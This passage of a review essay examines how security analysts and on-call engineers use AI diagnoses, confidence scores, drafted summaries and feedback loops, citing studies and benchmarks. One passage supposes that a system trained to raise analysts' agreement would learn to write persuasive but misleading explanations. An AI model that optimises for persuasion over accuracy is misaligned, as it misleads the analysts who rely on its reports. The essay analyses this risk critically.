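By the count in *PACE-LM*, GPT-4 named the right cause in 43.4% of incidents. A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows what that means for an engineer who follows every suggestion. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right,

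average time saved = *p* × time saved by a right cause − (1 − *p*) × time lost to a wrong one

When 43.4% of suggested causes are right, a right one must save at least 1.3 times as much time as a wrong one wastes (0.566 / 0.434) for engineers to avoid losing time on average. If a right cause saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30, the engineer loses an average of about eight minutes per incident.

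A good confidence score could turn the net loss of time from following every suggestion into a saving. Suppose a correct suggestion saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30, and the score splits the suggestions into two equal groups, one right 70% of the time and the other 17%. An engineer who follows only the first group saves an average of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 minutes on each of those incidents and loses only reading time on the others.

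*PACE-LM* describes a way to produce such a score without access to the inside of the model that made the diagnosis. The software first retrieves about 15 similar past incidents with their known causes. GPT-4 then does two jobs:

1. It writes several analyses of whether the past incidents provide enough evidence to judge the new one, and answers yes or no after each. The average is the first score.
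2. It writes several analyses of the proposed cause in the light of the past incidents, and rates the cause after each. The average is the second score.

A final step converts the two scores into a confidence level, using the settings that worked best on 2,000 other incidents. The first score was essential. When there was little evidence, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low, and the second score alone gave badly misleading confidence levels.

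The researchers measured how well calibrated these confidence levels were by grouping diagnoses by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the group's size. For example, if 60 diagnoses had 80% confidence and 70% of them were right, and another 40 had 30% confidence and 35% of them were right, the calibration error would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

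The researchers found that their scores were well calibrated, but a low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful score. A tool that gave every GPT-4 diagnosis a confidence of 43.4% would have a calibration error of zero, yet engineers couldn't use it to tell good diagnoses from bad. The labels of right and wrong were also imperfect because the team, to save money, had GPT-4 compare each proposed cause with the real one. Most importantly, the calibration tests didn't include any decisions by engineers, so they can't show whether someone who reads "30%" will reject a wrong cause that sounds right.

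Later interviews suggest that engineers interpret such scores in different ways. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built an agent that diagnoses failures in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. They found the model's own confidence unreliable, so they calculated a confidence label from how many of the agent's data queries succeeded and how many other kinds of source it had used. Of six on-call engineers, two found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One warned that "with too high a confidence, we guide the team into the wrong direction".

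The team's own tests give some support to that worry. For one alert about a high error rate, all 20 queries succeeded and all three other kinds of source contributed, so the diagnosis gets the top label, "Very High", under the published rules. Yet this was the only one of ten diagnoses that fell short on all three of correctness, evidence and usable fixes. The label measured how much evidence the agent had collected, but an engineer could easily read it as the chance that the diagnosis was right.

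### Summaries edited from an AI draft

The Google study by Kramer and colleagues examined the summary that an analyst writes after an investigation is finished. It involved 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, including phishing, malware and exposed passwords. The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model far less capable than current ones.

Analysts first read the full ticket, then chose between a summary a colleague had written at the time and one the model had written alone. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They noted that the model's summary had left out important details in 35% of comparisons and contained inaccuracies in 42%. One model summary made it seem that malware had been blocked before it could run, when its first stage had run. Another included a claim, found nowhere in the ticket, that a project's owner was improving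 security.

Human summaries had gaps too. In 41% of comparisons, analysts credited the model with relevant details, many of which the human summaries lacked. But analysts found factual errors in the human summaries in only 4% of comparisons, so the model was more likely to add something false. Such errors could matter a great deal in a document that auditors and lawyers rely on.

Fifteen analysts then wrote some summaries from scratch and produced others by editing AI drafts. They typically changed about a quarter of a draft. For 44% of the drafts, they reported correcting factual errors at least "somewhat". They found editing easier than writing from scratch in 48% of cases and harder in 17%. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant.

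Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited version in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the original in 17 and judged the rest equal. This is a strong result for the combination of analyst and model, but the comparison was not quite fair. People wrote the originals during their daily work, perhaps with other tickets waiting, while the editors had instructions on what a good summary contains and knew they were in a study. Comparing the edited drafts with the summaries that the same group wrote from scratch would have separated the effect of the model's draft from that of taking more care.

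A preference also doesn't show how many false statements remained after editing. Even a perfect summary would not show that a model can help with live diagnosis, because the ticket already contains everything the model needs to write the summary, but during an investigation nobody has written down the cause yet.

One participant valued writing summaries because it made them check one last time that the investigation had answered its original questions. An analyst who edits a fluent draft may skip that check. The study didn't measure whether analysts who wrote from scratch noticed more gaps in their investigations.

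### Attacks that the AI called harmless

To learn whether generated reasons help people decide, researchers have to show the reasons before participants know the answer. Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, did this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* with a Microsoft product that judges suspicious emails that employees report.

Each of the 167 analysts judged 25 real emails. One group worked without AI and got the emails in random order. A second group saw the agent's verdicts, with a short rationale for each in a separate file, and the emails that the agent classified as malicious came first in their queue. A third group got the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know that an AI was involved.

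The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue included one harmless email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled harmless, each with a rationale that fitted the email's content.

| Agent's verdict | Gave the same verdict, with the agent | Gave the same verdict, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, and right | 86% | 65% |
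| Malicious, but wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, but wrong | 46% | 17% |

The agent's "harmless" verdicts had a large effect, whether they were right or wrong. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw them missed the planted attack, compared with about 9 of 52 in the group without AI.

Analysts were still more accurate overall. Bono told them that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. Across 20 emails with that verdict, they would avoid about four false alarms (0.21 × 19) and miss about 0.29 more attacks, or roughly 14 false alarms avoided for each additional attack missed. This may be acceptable for most phishing emails, but not for one that gives an intruder the payroll clerk's password.

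Bono concludes that analysts didn't simply rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Each analyst saw only one email that the agent wrongly called malicious. Analysts with the agent called that email malicious six percentage points more often than those without it, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Analysts with the agent also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the group without AI, which suggests that they were investigating them.

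In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it considers harmless, so analysts review only the rest. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the gain was about threefold. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to analysts' seeing the agent's verdicts and rationales.

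No group saw the verdicts without the rationales, so the trial can't show how much of that 17% was due to the rationales or whether they made the missed attacks more likely.

Bono also argues that analysts need not review emails the agent labels harmless, since they mostly agree with the agent anyway. But 54% of analysts caught the planted attack even after seeing a wrong verdict and a misleading rationale, and no analyst could catch such an attack if the agent closed those emails automatically.

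### What analysts kept during live work

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked as analysts at a university's security operations centre for 14 months and built an agent that queries the centre's tools, drafts a report and recommends an action. Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 real tickets over about three months.

| Part of the agent's draft | Tickets on which analysts kept it |
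|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| The verdict | 72 (67%) |
| The recommended action | 74 (69%) |

Analysts were much more willing to use the agent's evidence than its judgement. The agent called 40 tickets uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from the same detection rule, which flags a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The agent treated each alert as odd, but the analysts knew that students run such tools all the time, a fact missing from everything the agent could query.

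At first, analysts barely used the agent. It reported the results of its lookups in text, and although the text was correct, they didn't want to put it in a report without checking it. One analyst repeated every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source page. The model could only write text, so it couldn't have invented the screenshots. Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the four weeks before this change, and on almost half of all tickets in the last four weeks of the recorded period. Other things changed during that time, but the analysts' comments also suggest that the screenshots contributed to the increase.

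A screenshot lets readers check a fact quickly, but the conclusion drawn from that fact can still be wrong. On one ticket, the agent reported that a machine's traffic matched known malware. It had taken the malware's identifier from a reference link in the alert, and nothing connected the malware to that machine. An accurate screenshot of the malware's page would have made this mistake look better supported.

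On another ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any lookup. The analyst found this out only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take such cases as a sign that analysts stayed alert. That is reasonable, but nobody independently checked the tickets, so it is unknown how many mistakes they missed. The researchers had offered the agent only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, so that its errors were less likely to go unnoticed.

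The time savings are uncertain as well. The three analysts who used the agent most estimated that it saved them 30% to 50% of their time. One of them closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent, compared with his or her own estimate of about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes with the agent, but had estimated 8 minutes by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The researchers had no measured times for work without the agent, and analysts chose which tickets to give it.

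### Engineers trust the cause more than the fix

On-call engineers made a similar distinction between evidence and advice. Senja and colleagues introduced ten faults into a test system, and their agent identified the cause each time, though two of the diagnoses lacked some detail. The recommended fixes were less reliable. One consisted of vague checks, and another included a command for Amazon's image store, although the faulty image came from a different company's store.

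All six engineers interviewed used the tool's diagnosis to form a first hypothesis, and all six questioned its fixes. One said they would fully trust the tool if it left out the fixes. The engineers' trust in the diagnoses fits the tool's record, but it doesn't show that they would notice a wrong diagnosis, because no diagnosis in the test missed the cause entirely.

There is some reason to doubt that these diagnoses would always help. An engineer from the partner company reviewed two raters' scores for the ten summaries and marked down four items that both raters had approved. One was advice to check the connection to a password store, although nothing in the evidence involved that store. Text can look complete to a technically trained reader even when an experienced responder would not act on it.

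The engineers thought the tool would save 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system and two to five minutes on routine problems. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that a diagnosis saves the most time on unfamiliar systems, where it is also hardest to check.

A wrong diagnosis can keep influencing people after they have rejected it. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) asked six practitioners at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment, to assess reports on two failed software tests. These were not live incidents, but the search for a cause is similar. One participant said that if the report describes something as normal, "you might not even think about looking there".

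The practitioners found the cited log entries among the most valuable parts of the report because the entries directed them to evidence before they had accepted or rejected the proposed cause. They had little use for the model's reasoning steps and suggested that the report initially hide them. Jansson and colleagues didn't measure whether the reports made anyone faster or more accurate, but the preference is consistent with what happened at the university SOC. Both groups wanted quick access to the underlying record more than an explanation of the model's reasoning.

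### How often agents are right

Agents have improved considerably since the Microsoft studies, partly because they can now query a running system instead of relying on a written summary. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on 90 simulated failures of cloud services. Depending on the agent and model, they correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the failures and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a security agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and 73.4% of false alarms.

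Agents score lower under harder conditions. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) had agents run a live service while about sixty faults occurred, many at the same time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often worked out which alerts belonged together and where the fault was, but almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active.

These benchmarks measure agents working alone, so they include no human decisions. When 72.6% of diagnoses are right, an engineer who follows every one breaks even if a right diagnosis saves about 0.4 times as much time as a wrong one wastes. The break-even ratio was 1.3 for GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models would probably bring it below 0.4. But this calculation treats the time lost to a wrong diagnosis as fixed, and that time may grow if engineers who have seen many right answers in a row take longer to suspect a wrong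 one.

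## Do feedback loops around explanations improve decisions?

No study has convincingly shown that a feedback loop around explanations leads operators to better decisions. People can use explanations to correct a simple model efficiently, but several tests of more ambitious systems used simulated users or a language-model judge instead of people. Learning from analysts' reasons is also risky, because analysts often make the right decision without giving the right reason.

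### Three ways to learn from an alert

Suppose the payroll clerk really had been on holiday, so the alert was false. An organisation could learn from this in three ways, each of which needs a separate test.

| Loop | What happens next | What would count as improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the model | The analyst reads that the new country added 0.25 to the score and marks it as weak evidence when an employee has a travel booking. Developers retrain the model. | The new model makes fewer mistakes on alerts it has not seen, for the same amount of analysts' time. |
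| Revising the explanation | The analyst complains that the explanation left out travel. Later explanations include travel bookings, but the model stays the same. | Analysts make more correct decisions with the new explanations than with the old ones. |
| Learning when to rely on the AI | The analyst finds out two days later that the alert was false and becomes more careful with alerts about new countries. | The analyst follows less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. |

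Success in one feedback loop doesn't guarantee success in another. For example, analysts who remember a model's old mistakes may keep rejecting its advice even after retraining has made it more accurate.

### Correcting a model through its explanation

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the first loop with a program that sorts messages about hockey and baseball into folders. It works in four steps:

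1. The program predicts a folder and shows which words, and which folder sizes, led to the prediction.
2. The user adds a word, removes one or changes its importance.
3. The program updates its predictions immediately and shows what changed.
4. The user checks the result and can undo the correction.

The program estimates how likely each word is in each folder:

probability of a word = (starting count + occurrences of the word) ÷ (the same sum for all words)

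The starting count is usually 1. Suppose "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. If the two folders have about the same total, the word is (1 + 1) / (1 + 0) = 2 times as likely in hockey. A user who knows the sport could raise the starting count for hockey to 9, which makes the word (9 + 1) / (1 + 0) = 10 times as likely. That correction has about the same effect as eight more hockey messages containing the word.

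Participants who used this program understood it 52% better than those with a conventional learning program, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is the best human evidence for the first loop, but the task was easier than triage because anyone who follows sport can see which folder a message belongs in, and the model was simple enough to explain completely. Kulesza and colleagues also warn that users' feedback can make predictions worse, so they recommend an undo function.

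With other models and explanations, people may not learn enough to predict what the model will do. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 people guessed a model's prediction for a review and then edited the review to lower the model's confidence. None of the explanations improved their guesses, but some helped them lower the confidence, including a list of a simple model's word weights. People can apparently learn which words to change without learning to predict the model's output.

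Explanations can also hide the mistakes that people are supposed to correct. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that people considered a classifier's mistakes more correct when the explanation showed them similar examples. A wrong answer may look reasonable if the examples show that the model applied a mislabelled case consistently.

### How accurate are people's corrections?

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of corrections in two experiments with 713 online participants. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box supposedly showed where an AI had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

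In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes were exactly right. Half of the others covered a quarter of the face, and the rest missed it completely. The figures below show how much of the correct area the boxes covered. The "before" figures follow from the experiment's design.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that were right | 100% | 80% |
| Boxes that were wrong or partly wrong | 12.5% | 69% |
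| All boxes | 65% | 76% |

Participants improved the boxes overall but made some correct ones worse. The damage occurred mostly with difficult images, where coverage of the right boxes fell to 67%, compared with 92% for easy images.

Whether such feedback helps therefore depends on how good the explanations already are. Participants gained 56.5 percentage points on wrong boxes and lost 20 on right ones. If these figures held, feedback would make the boxes worse on average once more than about 74% were right (56.5 / 76.5). An organisation with a good detector might do better to ask for corrections only when an explanation shows signs of being wrong.

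Analysts with more time and relevant knowledge might do less damage. The experiments also can't show whether the corrections would have improved a model, because the AI was fictitious and did not learn from them.

### A factory inspector made of software

*Interactive anomaly detection* applies the first loop to equipment or products that look abnormal. In *Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings* (Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid, 2024), a model labels photographs of metal castings and welds as good or defective and highlights the pixels behind each decision. An inspector can correct the label or mark the real defect. The software then creates extra training images that focus on the marked area and retrains the model. After a wrong label, the inspector also gives feedback on two similar images, one from each class.

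| New training data | Accuracy on castings after 10 retrainings | Accuracy on welds after 7 retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 82% | 80% |
| Images the model was least sure about | 89% | 75% |
| Unsure images and similar ones | 92% | 83% |
| Unsure images with corrected explanations | 92% | 83% |
| Unsure and similar images with corrected explanations | 93% | 88% |

The corrected explanations added one percentage point of accuracy for castings and five for welds, as the third and last rows show. The published weld accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 40 images, and in a set that size five points is a difference of two welds. Most of the gain on castings seems to have come from choosing better images.

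The software in these tests took its corrections from defect marks an expert had made in advance, so no inspector took part and every correction was perfect. Real inspectors would make mistakes and need time, possibly a lot. For the type of model tested, the most strongly highlighted pixel lay inside the defect in only 20% of defective welds, so an inspector might have to correct most of the explanations.

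*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) also tested learning with simulated users, but it measured real people's beliefs about a model as it learned. Without explanations, 35% of participants believed the model had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when successive explanations moved towards that rule and fell to 12% when they did not. Explanations may therefore help people see whether their corrections are working, even if they don't make the corrections better.

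### A field experiment with five analysts

*Human-in-the-Loop Explainable AI for Reliable Autonomous Cybersecurity Infrastructure*, a 2026 preprint, reports a test of the first loop with operators. Five security analysts used a prototype for six months while engineers staged attacks on about 50 virtual machines. The prototype passed a decision to an analyst when its confidence was low or it was about to take a drastic action, such as blocking a whole domain. Analysts could correct its answer and state which feature should have mattered most, and the prototype was periodically retrained on their corrections.

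Unnecessary blocks and similar actions fell from 8.7 to 5.7 per 1,000 alerts. The average time before the system consistently detected a new kind of attack fell from 14.2 to 7.1 days.

These results are weak evidence that a feedback loop helps. The preprint compares them with a fully automated system's results from the month before, so the attacks and network traffic may have differed. It gives no margins of error and doesn't report how many attacks the system missed. It also calls the earlier system static, so it's unclear how that system learned to detect new attacks in 14.2 days.

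Even if the drop in unnecessary actions is real, analysts may have caused it simply by stopping bad actions before they happened. The preprint credits this check. Analysts took part in 8% of decisions, or about 80 in every 1,000. Some of those reviews had other purposes, but the rest could still account for the drop, which was three unnecessary actions per 1,000 alerts. A fair test would compare the prototype with a version in which analysts approve or reject actions but don't correct the model.

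### Changing how later explanations are written

Most tests of the second loop in security have not involved analysts' decisions. *Toward Human-Centered Explainability* (Padín-Torrente, Carneiro-Diaz and Ortega-Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that uses expert-checked knowledge to turn SHAP values for network alerts into plain language. Small language models' explanations scored much higher with this knowledge when another language model graded them against a rubric. This is promising for organisations that want to run a small model on their own machines, but a high grade doesn't show that an analyst will make a better decision.

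*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes testing a triage aid with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but leaves the study for future work. The feedback module in Rastogi and colleagues' CORTEX design is also untested.

The strongest human-subject evidence for this loop comes from experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason in which people's trust ratings determined which explanation they saw next. This reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the participants were doctors and members of the public, not system operators. At the university SOC studied by Banstola and colleagues, the researchers added screenshots to the agent's reports in response to analysts' complaints, and analysts then used the agent more. That increase is encouraging, but it doesn't show that analysts made more correct decisions.

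If the system favours explanations that people like or agree with, it may learn to write persuasive ones. In the invented example of 20 alerts, the explanation raised agreement with the AI but lowered accuracy, so a system trained to increase agreement would keep that explanation and write more like it. To avoid this, developers could judge each version by analysts' accuracy on alerts with known answers, including some that the AI got wrong.

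### Learning when to rely on the AI

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether finding out when an AI was wrong helps people decide when to follow it. In the study, 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI gave them advice and highlighted the ten words that had most influenced that advice.

Participants first judged ten reviews. Those in the three debugging groups then tried to find mistakes in the AI's advice and highlights on eight more reviews, and learned after each one what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without this feedback. Everyone then judged another ten reviews. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in both the first and last sets.

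| Debugging groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 68% | 66% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The exercise did not help participants judge when to rely on the AI. They followed less of its good advice and didn't get better at rejecting its bad advice. They would have scored 80% by always following the AI's advice.

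One likely reason is the choice of examples. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the exercise, so the feedback made it look much worse than it was. Participants already thought it was right only about six times in ten. He et al. suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early did the most harm, but they found no significant difference between groups that saw the examples in different orders.

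The exercise may not have caused the drop in accuracy. The changes in the debugging groups did not differ significantly from those in the control group, and some participants may have become tired, since the session took an average of 51 minutes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this exercise failed to help than that it caused harm.

A SOC could easily give analysts a similarly distorted picture. Suppose an AI labels 20 of 100 alerts hostile, 10 of them correctly, and the other 80 harmless, 78 of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If analysts investigate only the 20 alerts labeled hostile, they will find that half of those labels were wrong and never learn about the two attacks the AI missed. They may then trust its hostile labels too little and its harmless labels too much.

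People's impressions of an AI's accuracy can also change when its accuracy hasn't. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 people checked whether an AI had correctly found faces in photographs. Some only marked its answers right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around faces. The AI's accuracy was always 80%, but participants thought it was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Those who corrected the boxes also had a more negative view of how its accuracy had changed.

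Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting objective mistakes lowers trust and perceived accuracy. But neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment, so the conclusion relies partly on their earlier work. Participants who judged an AI that sorted textbook passages thought it became more accurate over time, although it didn't.

A running record of the AI's accuracy could correct such impressions, and might also dampen the swings in trust that security professionals describe after successes and failures. The record should restart when the model changes. Pesenti and colleagues found that an AI's accuracy before a supposed update had no clear effect on how much people agreed with it afterwards, perhaps because they reset their expectations.

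### Right decisions with the wrong reasons

The first two loops may depend on the reasons analysts give for their decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested such reasons at a European SOC that used no AI. Twelve analysts had 30 minutes to judge whether each of six cases from the SOC's own records was a real threat or a false alarm. They used their normal tools and wrote down their reasons.

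| Case | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct reasons (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection check | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on the Wi-Fi network | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | 10 | 4 |

The analysts' decisions were correct in 60 of 72 answers (83%). Of the 57 reasons they gave for those correct decisions, only 22 (39%) identified the actual cause. Almost half of all answers, 35 of 72, paired a correct decision with an incorrect or vague reason. (The case-by-case results add up to 23 correct reasons, one more than the published total.)

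Some of the rejected reasons were true but useless, such as a statement that the security software had recognised the script as malicious. Others relied on something that merely looked normal. Analysts' experience and confidence did not reliably predict whether they would give a good reason. Many analysts complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the company's list of machines.

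The analysts may not have been guessing. They had about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the cause but described it badly. Three reviewers judged the reasons and initially agreed on 82% of their codes. The study covered only one SOC and six selected cases, so the 39% figure can't be generalized to the profession. But a model that learns from written reasons would have the same problem whether analysts misunderstood the cause or just failed to write it down.

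### What a model could learn from these reasons

Suppose a model learns from 100 harmless alerts about developers' computers. The firewall accepted the connection each time because a rule permits it for developers. Analysts correctly close all 100 alerts, writing in 39 cases that the computer belongs to a developer and in the other 61 that the firewall accepted the connection.

If the model weights each reason by how often analysts give it, then

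harmless score = 0.39 × developer's computer + 0.61 × accepted by firewall

where each feature is 1 if true and 0 if false. The developers' alerts score 1.00, so a test on more of them would find nothing wrong. Then an intruder on the payroll server opens a connection that the firewall accepts. It scores 0.61, and if the software closes every alert above 0.50, nobody investigates the attack. With the right reason on all 100 alerts, the score would have been 0.

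This is a bad case because the wrong reasons all point to the same feature, whereas vague or varied reasons would mostly add noise. A shared mistake can also reinforce itself. The model's explanation, "closed because the firewall accepted the connection", would be faithful and match what analysts had written before, so they might accept it and add the same reason to the next round of training.

Training a system only on analysts' decisions keeps their bad reasons out of the training data, but their bad decisions remain. *CORTEX*, the paper on a team of triage agents, describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts automatically. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, participants called the two clearest real threats false alarms in four of 24 answers. A system that imitated those answers would learn to close alerts about similar attacks.

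### Checking the lessons before the model learns them

The organisation could catch some of these mistakes by waiting a few weeks before using a decision for training, then comparing it with what investigators found. It would also have to reopen a random sample of closed alerts, because it may otherwise never discover a missed attack. If one in 200 closed alerts was a real attack, analysts would need to reopen about 600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

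However, checking only whether a decision was correct would not catch any of the 35 incorrect or vague reasons that accompanied correct decisions. The correct answer may also be disputed. Moosmann and colleagues list the Windows connection check as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic.

A second reviewer could check the reason, but agreement between two people can be misleading. Suppose each reviewer independently gives the right reason 39% of the time, and the organisation keeps only reasons on which both agree. If everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong reason, then

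share of kept reasons that are right = 0.39² / (0.39² + 0.61²) = 29%

This is worse than the original 39%. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over five different reasons, the share rises to about 67%. So a second reviewer is most useful when the two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. The reviewer should write their own reason before seeing the first analyst's reason or the AI's explanation, and should ideally know things the first analyst doesn't, such as how the developers' network works.

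Reviewers can also look for counterexamples. If an analyst writes that an alert is harmless because the firewall accepted the connection, a reviewer could quickly show that this reason is inadequate by finding confirmed attacks that the firewall also accepted. Developers could then test each retrained model on a separate set of confirmed attacks and false alarms before analysts use it, and restore the old version if the new one misses more attacks.
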